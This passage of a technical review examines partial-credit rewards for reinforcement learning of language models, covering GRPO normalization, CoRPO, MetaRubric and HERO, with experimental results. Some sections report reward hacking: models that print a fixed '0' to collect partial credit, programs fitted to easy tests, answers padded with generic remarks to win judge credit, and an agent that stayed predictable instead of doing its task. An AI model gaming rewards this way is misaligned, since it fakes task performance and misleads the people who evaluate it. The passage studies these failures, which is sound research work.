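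But when a rollout ends, the potential of its final state, $\Phi(s_N)$, remains in the total. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a starting state with zero potential, reaching them gives shaped rewards of $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so the second gets the higher shaped reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step doesn't help, because the potential of the second-to-last state would remain instead.

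The solution is to set the potential to zero at the end. Suppose the potential of a partly written program rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.5, then 0.8. These steps earn rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the final step subtracts 0.8. The total is zero, the same as for a program whose potential stayed at 0.

Partial credit in GRPO leaves out that last deduction. With $\gamma = 1$, the term $\lambda r$ in the mixed reward is a final potential that stays in the score, so the theorem does not cover it. Setting this potential to zero would restore the guarantee. However, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when only reaching a goal is rewarded, this gives every finite episode that misses the goal the same total. GRPO compares totals, so an all-fail group would again have zero advantages.

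Crediting each token only with the rewards that come after it would not change this. With $\gamma = 1$, the shaping rewards that follow state $s_t$ add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ no matter which token the model writes next, so on average they don't change the update. Potential-based shaping is more useful in algorithms such as Q-learning, which keep an estimate of the future reward for each action. In these algorithms, the potential acts as a better initial estimate.

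### When the two goals agree

A reward that the theorem doesn't cover can still have the right best policy. The theorem's converse holds only without further assumptions, and some reasonable assumptions are enough for partial credit to have the right best policy.

If the model can learn to solve every problem with certainty, and only a full success earns the top score, then the policy with $p = 1$ is best under either reward. In the example, the test pass rate would favour B too if training could raise B's success rate above 80%, but the rewards conflict because B is stuck at 30%. Real models do get stuck, since they have limited capacity and training time and use the same weights for all problems, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect policies they can reach. Potential-based shaping with a zero final potential is safe here too, since it preserves the order of all policies, not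 just the best one, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states.

If one policy succeeds more often than another and its failures score at least as well on average, partial credit still ranks it higher. This is because a policy with success rate $p$ and average failure score $f$ has an expected reward of $p + (1-p)f$, which rises with both $p$ and $f$. Strategies A and B don't meet this condition, because B succeeds more often but its failures average zero, while A's average 0.8.

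A small enough $\lambda$ also works. The average test pass rate lies between 0 and 1, so $\lambda r$ can shift the comparison between two policies by at most $\lambda$. If the policy with the highest success rate leads all others by more than $\lambda$, it stays first. In the example, any $\lambda$ below 0.3 guarantees the right choice, whatever the two strategies' test pass rates are. Partial credit then mostly affects the ranking of policies with nearly equal success rates, including policies that all have success rates near zero.

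### Programs written for the partial credit

A model can learn an exploit without planning it. If the model occasionally produces the exploit and that rollout scores above the group's mean, the update makes similar rollouts more likely.

Even a small partial credit can lead a model to collect it instead of solving the problem. *Agnostics* (2025), a project that trains models to write less common programming languages, trained Qwen3-4B on programming-contest problems in Lua. A program earned 1 if it passed all the tests and 0.2 if it ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. The models often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". On held-out problems from the same source, two models trained with the partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained without it. The gap was smaller on a second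 set of problems (18.6% and 20.2% against 23.0%) and could be chance, since two other runs without partial credit scored 19.9% and 21.6% there.

It isn't hard to see why printing "0" paid off. It earns 0.2 every time. Say a genuine attempt succeeds with probability $p$, crashes with probability $d$, and otherwise prints a wrong answer. Its average reward is

$$p + 0.2\,(1-p-d) = 0.2 + 0.8p - 0.2d,$$

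which beats 0.2 only if $p > d/4$. On a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, printing "0" is the better strategy as soon as genuine attempts crash more than 20% of the time. That is quite plausible in a language that the model knows poorly.

The staged reward in *SecureCodeRL* is more generous. A program scores 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints any output, which leaves only 0.4 for passing tests. If every program has valid syntax and passes either all of the tests or none, a genuine attempt gets a higher average reward than printing "0" only if it succeeds more often than it crashes.

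Credit for passing tests is harder to exploit than credit for running, but not by much if most of the tests are easy. If a problem's answer is YES or NO and eight of its ten tests expect NO, a program that always prints NO scores 0.8 without reading its input. This is an example of strategy A. Li and colleagues warn that the test pass rate can reinforce brute-force heuristics and programs fitted to the given tests, while penalising programs that need only a minor fix.

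Some developers avoid partial credit for this reason. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, DeepCoder's training rewarded a program only if it passed every sampled test within a time limit, to keep the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling only the simple cases. A binary reward gives no credit for solving only the easy part, though a wrong program can still earn the reward if the tests are weak.

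### Rubric credit for missing content

A test reliably shows whether the output matched, but a rubric score also depends on a judge model, which can mark a requirement as met when it isn't. Fan and Yoon use the term *vacuous credit* for one such error, in which the judge gives credit for information or an action that is entirely absent from the answer.

In their example, a patient asks how often to attend checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model responds that guidelines differ between regions, but doesn't ask for the location or give a schedule. The judge still marks the requirement as met.

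To see what this does over a training run, Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with requirements written by physicians. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. They then scored the models on separate test conversations with a panel of three stronger judges, counting a requirement as met only if all three agreed. The training reward rose while the panel's scores fell. Requiring all three to agree would make the panel's scores lower than a single judge's, but it doesn't explain the opposite trends.

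They also tested whether the judges' awards depended on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that met a given requirement and kept the generic statements. The other removed the generic statements and kept the required content. The table gives the share of awards that remained after each edit.

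| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content eliminated some awards, especially with the newer judge, but most remained. Some of these might be legitimate if GPT-5.5 left traces of the content, but it would have had to do so very often to explain figures this high.

Wrongly crediting an answer with one requirement can reverse the update's effect on that answer. Suppose eight answers are scored on ten equally weighted requirements and their mean score is 0.45. An answer that scores 0.40 is below the mean, so the update makes it less likely. If the judge wrongly credits it with one more requirement, its score rises to 0.50 and the mean to only 0.4625, so the update makes it more likely. General remarks and safety advice fit almost any question, so a model can learn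 to use them to get undeserved credit across questions.

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, counters this by counting only the lowest of its three scores for each requirement. An answer that never asks for the patient's location should get zero for content, and therefore no credit for that requirement. MetaRubric also caps the total rubric score according to how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, and reduces it for irrelevant or padded writing.

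The rest of the method makes the requirements more specific. It pairs each question with a copy in which one relevant fact differs, such as the patient's age, so that a stock response is less likely to satisfy both rubrics. A response earns further reward if a small reader model can answer factual questions using only the response's text. Between training stages, the method gives more weight to requirements that the model often misses and rewrites vague ones. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location".

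On PubMedQA, where the model answers yes, no or maybe to biomedical questions, MetaRubric raised accuracy over plain GRPO with an unchanging judge:

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

The 20.4-point gain on the last model is large, but Dr. GRPO gets most of it without any of these checks. For Qwen3-8B, the lead over Dr. GRPO is two questions out of 500. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

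Removing the evidence checks is a better test of the correction itself. When Fan and Yoon did this and kept the rest of the method, scores fell by 1.22 points on the hard part of HealthBench and by 2.59 on questions about dental X-rays. The full method beat GRPO by 2.46 and 3.17 points on these, so the checks may account for a good part of the improvement. Better rubric wording alone does not seem to be enough, since a model trained from the start on the final, revised rubric scored 9.04 on hard HealthBench questions, below plain GRPO's 10.56.

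### The case for a biased signal

An unbiased signal that is almost always zero may be less useful than a biased one that is nonzero more often. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* deliberately keeps nonzero final potentials, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Training is slow when the reward varies little among the answers a model is likely to produce, even if the reward ranks all answers perfectly. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward's variance, averaged over the training prompts. For a binary reward on a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the model almost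 never succeeds. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so it excludes the additional risk that a run never samples a success.

In a test of this idea, Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, was trained on general requests. A high-quality reward model stood in for the true goal, and less accurate reward models were trained to imitate it. The imitations ranked pairs of the model's own answers the same way as the true reward only 59–66% of the time, but their scores varied more. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imitation could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. With longer training on an imitation, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. High variance was not enough on its own. Among several public reward models, the one with the most variance was inaccurate, and the large gains in its own score did not carry over to the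 true reward.

The same trade-off appears in the gradient of the average partial-credit score:

$$\nabla\mathbb{E}[R] = (1-f)\,\nabla p + (1-p)\,\nabla f .$$

On a problem with a tiny success rate, $\nabla p$ is tiny too, so the update's direction comes almost entirely from $\nabla f$, which improves the failures' scores. This helps if better-scoring failures are a step toward a correct answer, because the two gradients then point broadly the same way. If they point in opposite directions, the update lowers $p$.

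When $p$ is already close to zero, however, lowering it further does little harm. Suppose a run samples ten groups of 16 rollouts for a problem with $p = 0.001$. If $p$ stays the same, the chance of at least one success is 15%. If partial credit raises $p$ to 0.01 after the first five groups, the chance is 59%. If it lowers $p$ to 0.0001 instead, the chance is still 8%. The danger is greater for problems the model already solves sometimes, because a habit such as printing "0" can spread to them through the shared weights.

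One way to limit the damage is to use partial credit only temporarily. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, that gradually shrinks the added rewards so that only the original goal remains by the end of training. Shrinking the rewards corrects the goal but doesn't undo what the model has learned. If the model uses strategy A 99% of the time when the binary reward returns, it succeeds on only 0.3% of attempts, and about 95% of groups of 16 will be all-fail.

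## How GRPO changes the size and sign of partial credit

Giving partial credit a small weight, or shrinking that weight during training, limits how much partial credit can add to the average reward. But in an all-fail group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Subtracting the group's mean also gives a positive advantage to any failure that scored above it.

### A small gap gets a full-size advantage

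Suppose seven answers in a group of eight have the same reward and the eighth scores higher by $\delta$. The mean is then $\delta/8$ above the common reward and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8$, so the advantages are

$$\hat A_{\text{best}} = \frac{7\delta/8}{\sqrt{7}\,\delta/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65, \qquad \hat A_{\text{others}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx -0.38 .$$

The gap $\delta$ cancels, so it doesn't matter whether the eighth answer is much better or barely better:

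| Group of eight programs | Gap | Best program's advantage | Same, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full pass, seven that pass no test | 1 | +2.65 | +0.875 |
| One passes 1 of 10 tests, seven pass none | 0.1 | +2.65 | +0.088 |
| One passes 51 of 100 tests, seven pass 50 | 0.01 | +2.65 | +0.009 |

A failed response that passes one more test than the rest of its group therefore gets as large an advantage as the only correct answer in a binary group. The small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator matters only when the standard deviation is nearly as small as $\epsilon$, which is typically 0.0001 or less.

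A weight on the partial credit cancels in the same way. With the mixed reward $\mathbf{1}[\text{full pass}] + \lambda r$, every reward in an all-fail group is $\lambda r$. The factor $\lambda$ multiplies both each reward's distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same for $\lambda = 0.01$ as for $\lambda = 1$. The weight does affect the advantages in groups that contain a success. If program 8 in the eight-program group had passed all ten tests, then with $\lambda = 0.1$ every failing program would have an advantage between −0.43 and −0.29.

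This can undo the protection that a small $\lambda$ was meant to give. Take strategies A and B again. A always passes 80% of the tests, and suppose B passes all of them 1% of the time and none otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.01$, A's average reward is 0.008 and B's is 0.0101, so B is the better strategy under this reward. Suppose the model samples programs in groups of eight and uses each strategy half of the time. About 96% of the groups contain no full pass. In those groups, the A programs outscore the failed B programs, and the A programs' advantages add up to about +3.7 per group. In the other 4%, they add up to about −1.3. On average, the update strongly favours A. Without the division, it would slightly favour B.

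GRPO amplifies errors in the scores in the same way. If eight answers deserve the same rubric score and the judge wrongly credits one with meeting a requirement, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also help partial credit. Without it, a group whose best program passes only one more test in a hundred than the others would hardly change the model. But a full-size update is useful only if the higher-scoring failed program is closer to a solution, and the division doesn't account for that.

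### Fractional rewards in a recommendation task

The amplification occurs only with rewards that can take more than two values. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives how large it can get, in work that trained models to answer requests for recommendations on Reddit. Several people usually reply to a request, each naming different films or books. One possible reward for recommending a film or book is the share of those people who named it. With $n$ people, this reward is a multiple of $1/n$, like a test pass rate with $n$ tests.

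The model writes eight lists of titles per request, and the trainer compares them position by position. With binary rewards, the standard deviation of eight rewards that aren't all equal is between 0.33 (a 7–1 split) and 0.5 (a 4–4 split), so dividing by it is the same as multiplying by a number between 2 and about 3. With fractional rewards, the standard deviation can be far smaller, and their Proposition 2 states that dividing by it can then amplify one person's vote $n$-fold. If no one named seven of the eight titles at a position, the eighth gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named it or all 40 did.

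In one run with this reward and no control on list length, Llama-3.2-3B diverged. After about 850 steps, its KL divergence from the reference copy rose from 0.6 to 47. With a length control, the same reward trained Qwen3.5-2B without trouble and matched the result of a binary reward for any title that at least one person had named. The model and the length control both differ between these runs, so the divergence can't be attributed to the scaling alone. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe the proposition as a worst case.

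They also tried dividing by the standard deviation over the whole batch of 384 lists instead of over each group. One vote then stays 40 times smaller than 40 votes. The averaged reward kept improving with this batch-level scale. On Qwen3.5-2B, however, dividing per group gave slightly better recommendations. The model's lists contained 22.5% of the titles people had named, compared with 22.0% under the batch-level scale.

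A batch-level scale would also make $\lambda$ effective again in all-fail groups, as long as the batch contains some full passes. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.3, a single full pass among seven zeros gets an advantage of +2.9, and a program that scores 0.1 above seven equal failures gets +0.29. But if every group in the batch is all-fail, $\lambda$ cancels as before.

### An agent that learned to be predictable

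*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) showed that amplifying a minor reward can ruin a training run. Most of the runs used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent, a Qwen3 model, had up to 50 steps to complete each task, and earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step it also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether objects would be visible. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent earned $\lambda = 0.1$ times the change in that score since the previous step.

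These changes telescope, so predictions could add at most 0.1 to a rollout's total, which is small next to a reward of 10. This isn't partial credit for the task, because an accurate prediction need not bring the agent closer to finishing. But when all the rollouts in a group fail, their totals differ almost entirely because of the predictions (there was also a small penalty for invalid actions), so the division amplifies these differences just as it would amplify partial credit.

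The amplification was unusually strong here because the trainer pooled all the steps of a group's four rollouts, up to 200 in total, and computed one mean and one standard deviation for the pool. An outlier among 200 values can have an advantage of about 14, compared with at most 1.5 among four values. In all-fail groups, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 with division by the standard deviation and about 0.1 without it.

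Every ALFWorld run that kept both the division and the prediction reward collapsed, unless it also dropped the all-fail groups. This happened with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 34% of its test tasks at step 25 and none at step 85. By then its predictions were perfect, because it spent all 50 steps in situations that it could predict. (The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that wants to avoid surprises doesn't simply sit in a dark room.) For the same model, final results under different versions of the training were:

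| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, usual division | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, usual division | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, usual division, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Random reward of matching variance, usual division | 23.4% |

Leaving out the division prevented the collapse entirely, but the prediction reward still wasn't useful, since the model did just as well without it. Most of these figures come from a single training run and small test samples, so gaps of a few points mean little. A drop from 50% to 1%, however, is far too large to be chance.

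Wang tried $\lambda$ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the advantages were about equally large each time, as the algebra predicts. All three runs ended with at most 1% of tasks completed. Gradually shrinking $\lambda$ to zero also failed. Task completion began to decline when $\lambda$ was still about 0.07, and it did not recover during some 30 final steps in which the prediction reward was practically gone. Shrinking $\lambda$ much faster, before the decline set in, left the model completing 40.1% of tasks. Phasing out an extra reward can therefore work under GRPO, but its weight has to reach zero early, because in an all-fail group a smaller nonzero weight produces advantages that are about as large.

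Amplified noise from the random reward more than halved the number of completed tasks, but the model never got stuck at zero, presumably because no behaviour would reliably earn the reward. In the comparison runs with plain GRPO, the division also amplified the penalty for invalid actions, and none of those runs collapsed. The amplification thus did the most damage when the model could raise the extra reward by a habit that kept it from completing tasks.

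Ordinary partial credit in groups of eight can't produce advantages above 2.65, so the effect should be milder than in this experiment. But it can also occur outside all-fail groups. Wang also saw the prediction reward fail in WebShop, a simulated online shop with graded scores, where the scores within a group were often so close that the prediction reward dominated.

### The least bad failure gets a positive advantage

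Leaving out the division by the standard deviation corrects the size of the advantages but not their sign. Rewards minus their mean always add up to zero, so unless all the rewards are equal, at least one answer gets a positive advantage, however bad it is.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, regard this as a defect, because in their view training should never make a failed answer more likely. They observed it while training Qwen3-8B as a verifier, a model that judges other models' answers. The verifier reads a question with two candidate answers, usually one right and one wrong, and rates each of them −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depends on how far it rates the right answer above the wrong one:

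| Rating of the right answer minus rating of the wrong one | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, −1 or −2 | −1 |
| −3 or −4, or an invalid response | −2 |

These rewards are ordinal, so their order is meaningful but the distances between them are somewhat arbitrary. A negative reward means that the verifier failed to prefer the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a response earned −1 in a group with a mean of −1.125, so its advantage before any scaling was +0.125. A group with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would have that mean, and GRPO would make the seven wrong verdicts more likely because the eighth was worse. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of the rollouts failed but still had a positive advantage.

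CoRPO (Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization) raises the baseline to a fixed threshold $c$ whenever the group's mean $\mu$ is lower:

$$b = \max(c, \mu), \qquad A_i = R_i - b .$$

A failure with a reward below $c$ then always has a negative advantage. When the group's mean is above $c$, the method is the same as GRPO without the division, so it still compares good answers with one another. For the verifier, $c = 0$ separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

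### Choosing the threshold

The eight programs have a mean test pass rate of 0.275. With $c = 0.9$, the baseline is 0.9 and every program gets a negative advantage:

| Test pass rate | Number of programs | GRPO | GRPO without the division | CoRPO, $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −0.99 | −0.275 | −0.9 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.075 | −0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +0.81 | +0.225 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | +1.89 | +0.525 | −0.1 |

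The ranking is the same in every column, but CoRPO expresses it only through the size of the penalties.

If $c$ were exactly 1, a full pass would get an advantage of $1 - 1 = 0$, because its reward is 1. The model would then learn only from penalties. With $c = 0.9$, a full pass gets at most +0.1, which is small next to the −0.9 for a program that passes nothing. If no failure is allowed a positive advantage, more tests shrink the advantage of a full pass further. With 100 tests, the best possible failure scores 0.99, so $c$ must be at least 0.99 and a full pass gets at most +0.01.

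A gap between the scores of successes and failures avoids this. The rewards used by Garg and colleagues have such a gap, since the worst success scores 0.5 and the best failure scores −1. The test pass rate has no gap, but the mixed reward $\mathbf{1}[\text{full pass}] + \lambda r$ does. Failures score less than $\lambda$ and a full pass scores $1 + \lambda$, so with $c = \lambda$ a full pass gets an advantage of up to +1 and every failure gets a negative one.

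Dividing CoRPO's advantages by the group's standard deviation would be a mistake. If seven programs pass no tests and one passes one of ten, the standard deviation is 0.033. With $c = 0.9$, the advantages would go from −0.9 and −0.8 to about −27 and −24. Their signs would still be right, but this one group of near-identical failures would far outweigh the rest of the batch.

### What clipping the baseline changes

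The sign of a single answer's advantage matters less than it seems. Over all the rollouts that a model might produce, the gradient $s_i$ of the log-probability averages zero, so a constant baseline drops out of the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}[(R_i - c)\,s_i] = \nabla\mathbb{E}[R] - c\,\mathbb{E}[s_i] = \nabla\mathbb{E}[R].$$

As long as every group's mean is below the threshold, CoRPO therefore moves the model in the same average direction as GRPO without the division, toward a higher average partial credit. If strategy A has the higher average test pass rate, both methods favour A, although CoRPO never gives an A program a positive advantage. It penalises the A programs less than the failed B programs, which has the same effect on average. (When the mean is sometimes above the threshold and sometimes below it, the baseline is no longer constant and the two methods can differ somewhat.)

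For the same group, GRPO moves probability from the five worse programs to the three better ones. CoRPO lowers the probability of all eight, so that probability has to go to programs the model didn't sample. This could help exploration if a correct program is among them. But a baseline far from the average reward makes the update vary more from group to group, so training may need more groups to move in the right direction.

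Garg and colleagues trained one pair of verifiers on coding questions and another pair on mathematics questions, then tested all four on both subjects. In the table, pass@16 is the share of test items on which at least one of 16 verdicts was right, and the average is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO pass@16 | CoRPO pass@16 | GRPO average | CoRPO average |
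|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 87.8% | 87.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 88.8% | 90.1% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 89.3% | 88.4% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 83.4% | 83.9% | 47.0% | 47.2% |

GRPO did better on the subject used for training, and CoRPO did better on the other. The paper interprets this as better generalisation by CoRPO, but no gap exceeds 1.6 points. The test sets have 196 coding items and 157 mathematics items, so CoRPO's 1.3-point lead in pass@16 amounts to two items. Pass@16 is also an odd measure for this task, because a verifier that rated answers at random would prefer the right one 37.5% of the time and so score 99.9%. The average score is more informative, and CoRPO's gain in it on the unfamiliar subject is 1.5 points in one case and 0.2 in the other.

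The experiment also provides little evidence about all-fail groups in which every reward is equal. CoRPO would penalise every answer in such a group, but the trainer discarded groups whose rewards did not vary.

### A correct answer with a negative advantage

The opposite error can occur when a reward mixes correctness with other qualities. *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The reward gives +1 for a valid proof and −1 for an invalid one. It adds a score for brevity and one for avoiding repetition, each between −1 and 1, with equal weights.

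Suppose one proof in a group of eight is valid but long and repetitive, and scores $1 - 0.9 - 0.5 = -0.4$. The other seven are short and wrong, and each scores $-1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 0.8$. The valid proof then has an advantage of −2.65, so the update makes it less likely and the seven wrong ones more likely.

The test pass rate alone can't give a correct answer a negative advantage, because a full pass has the highest possible score and so is never below the group's mean. That can happen only with an extra reward that lifts a wrong answer, or another correct one, above it. A correct answer can get a negative advantage even when the correct answers average above the group's mean, although Yan and colleagues claim otherwise in their proof. For example, if two correct answers score 2.0 and 0.9 and two wrong ones score 0.8 each, the group's mean is 1.125. The second correct answer is below that mean,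 although the correct answers average 1.45.

One remedy, the equal-right advantage, takes its sign from the proof checker and only its size from the other scores. The trainer rescales the combined score for brevity and non-repetition to $\hat S$, which runs from 0 for the worst answer in the group to 1 for the best. A valid proof gets an advantage of $+\hat S$, and an invalid one gets $-(1-\hat S)$. The trainer uses these advantages when the share of valid proofs in the group is below a set level, and the usual GRPO formula when it is above that level.

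If the test pass rate replaced these scores, the eight programs would get advantages of −1, −0.75, −0.375 and 0, from worst to best. No failure gets a positive advantage, but the rescaling still doesn't reflect the absolute size of the gaps. If seven programs passed no tests and one passed a single test, the seven would get −1 and the other would get 0. The valid proof in the example above has the lowest combined score in its group, so $\hat S = 0$ and its advantage is zero. That is better than −2.65, but the model still doesn't learn from the only valid proof.

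Yan and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with each type of reward and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Training | MiniF2F | MathOlympiadBench (360 problems) | PutnamBench (644 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, binary reward | 84.8% | 61 solved | 27 solved |
| GRPO, combined reward | 83.2% | 59 solved | 24 solved |
| Equal-right advantage | 85.3% | 62 solved | 31 solved |

The combined reward made the proofs shorter but reduced accuracy somewhat, and the equal-right advantage avoided that loss. The training data also differed, with 30% hard problems for the equal-right version and 20% for the GRPO versions, the share that worked best for each. The complete method, GDEPO, solved 46 of the PutnamBench problems, but it also samples more proofs when a whole group fails and trains longer on the problems that the extra samples solve. The extra sampling alone raised the count from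 25 for the original model to 36, a larger gain than the equal-right advantage produced.

The experiment tests protection against wrong signs more than it tests partial credit. A short invalid proof is not necessarily closer to being valid than a long one, so there is no particular reason to expect that ranking failures by length will lead the model to a first success.

### Reward models kept within bounds

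A third approach keeps the checker's verdict and uses a reward model, a second model trained to score answers, to rank the answers within each verdict. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, call their version HERO. The trainer separates the answers that passed the checker from those that didn't. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores to a number $x$ between 0 and 1. The reward is then

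$$R = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha x & \text{if the answer failed,} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta x & \text{if it passed.} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, failures score between −0.05 and 0.05 and successes score between 0.95 and 1.05, so no failure can outscore a success, even if the reward model rates the failure higher.

In an all-fail group, these bounds have no effect on the advantages. The rescaling only shifts and stretches the reward model's scores, and GRPO's normalization undoes both, so the advantages are the same as if the reward model had been the only reward. The highest-scoring failure gets a full-size positive advantage, and $\alpha$ cancels just as $\lambda$ did. HERO's guarantee therefore covers only groups with both successes and failures.

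HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. GRPO's division would cancel this weight too. Yet Tao and colleagues report that the weight raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are difficult to check automatically. Either their trainer skips the division or applies the weight after it, or the gain has another cause.

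The overall results are good. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers and tested it on four benchmarks of that kind, as well as on HardVerify-Math:

| Reward | Easily checked answers | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Weighted sum of the two, best of three weights | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

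Keeping the reward model's score within bounds worked better than adding it to the checker's score. Ranking failures seems to matter more than ranking successes. When the reward model ranked only failures, accuracy on HardVerify-Math was 68.4%, compared with 65.2% when it ranked only successes and 62.2% when it ranked neither.

Some of those failures may have been correct answers in a format that the checker didn't recognise, and a positive advantage is the right outcome for them. On a sample of answers to HardVerify-Math problems, the checker accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones. The reward model can also be wrong. With a low cut-off, it accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

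Training on problems with hard-to-check answers is a tougher test, because the checker often rejects every answer in a group and only the reward model ranks them. HERO's lead over the reward model alone was smaller there, at 1.7 points on easily checked answers and 2.8 on hard-to-check ones. In a separate experiment on such problems, training with only the reward model raised the average reward-model score throughout the first 150 steps, but accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and practically zero at step 150.

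## What test-based partial credit did in coding experiments

Partial credit is easiest to test in programming, because most problems come with tests and a trainer only has to replace the binary reward with the test pass rate. In the most careful comparison of the two rewards, using the pass rate made almost no difference to the final success rate for most models, and slightly fewer problems were solved at least once. In other experiments, partial credit reportedly produced large gains, and in one case a collapse.

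### Same training, different reward

Li and colleagues trained two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B) and one non-reasoning model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on 3,521 Python contest problems and tested them on 403 later problems. Each run made 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem, or about 14 passes through the training set. Training was strictly on-policy, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, so under the binary reward an all-fail group had no effect on the model.

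In the table, pass@1 is the average success rate, and pass@16 is the share of test problems that at least one of 16 programs solved.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, test pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
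| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit lowered pass@1 by 2.2 points on Qwen3-4B and hardly changed it elsewhere. It lowered pass@16 in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points, or seven to nine problems. Any one of these drops could be due to chance. For the model and algorithm in the first row, the binary run solved 15 test problems that the partial-credit run missed, and the partial-credit run solved 8 that the binary run missed. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a fifth of the time. Drops in all four comparisons are less likely to be due to chance, although the comparisons all use the same test problems.

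The training problems are a more direct check on all-fail groups. If partial credit helps a model start learning problems where every answer fails, the partial-credit run should solve some problems that the binary run never does. For the first row, both runs solved 2,650 of the training problems and neither solved 774, so they agreed on 97%. Of the remaining 97 problems, one run solved 52 and the other solved 45. Each run left about 820 problems unsolved, and the other run solved only about 6% of those.

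Partial credit sped up early training. Under GRPO, the partial-credit run was clearly ahead at first, but the binary run caught up. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's standard-deviation scaling, which RLOO lacks, amplifies the advantages of partly correct programs while full passes are rare. The final results were similar under both algorithms, so the scaling seems to affect early learning speed more than final performance.

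They also tried two ways to keep the benefit of partial credit without its drawbacks, again on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO. One gave harder tests more weight, following *MiMo*. The other used the test pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Test pass rate | 40.9% | 55.6% |
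| Test pass rate, weighted by difficulty | 40.4% | 55.3% |
| Test pass rate, then binary | 40.6% | 57.8% |

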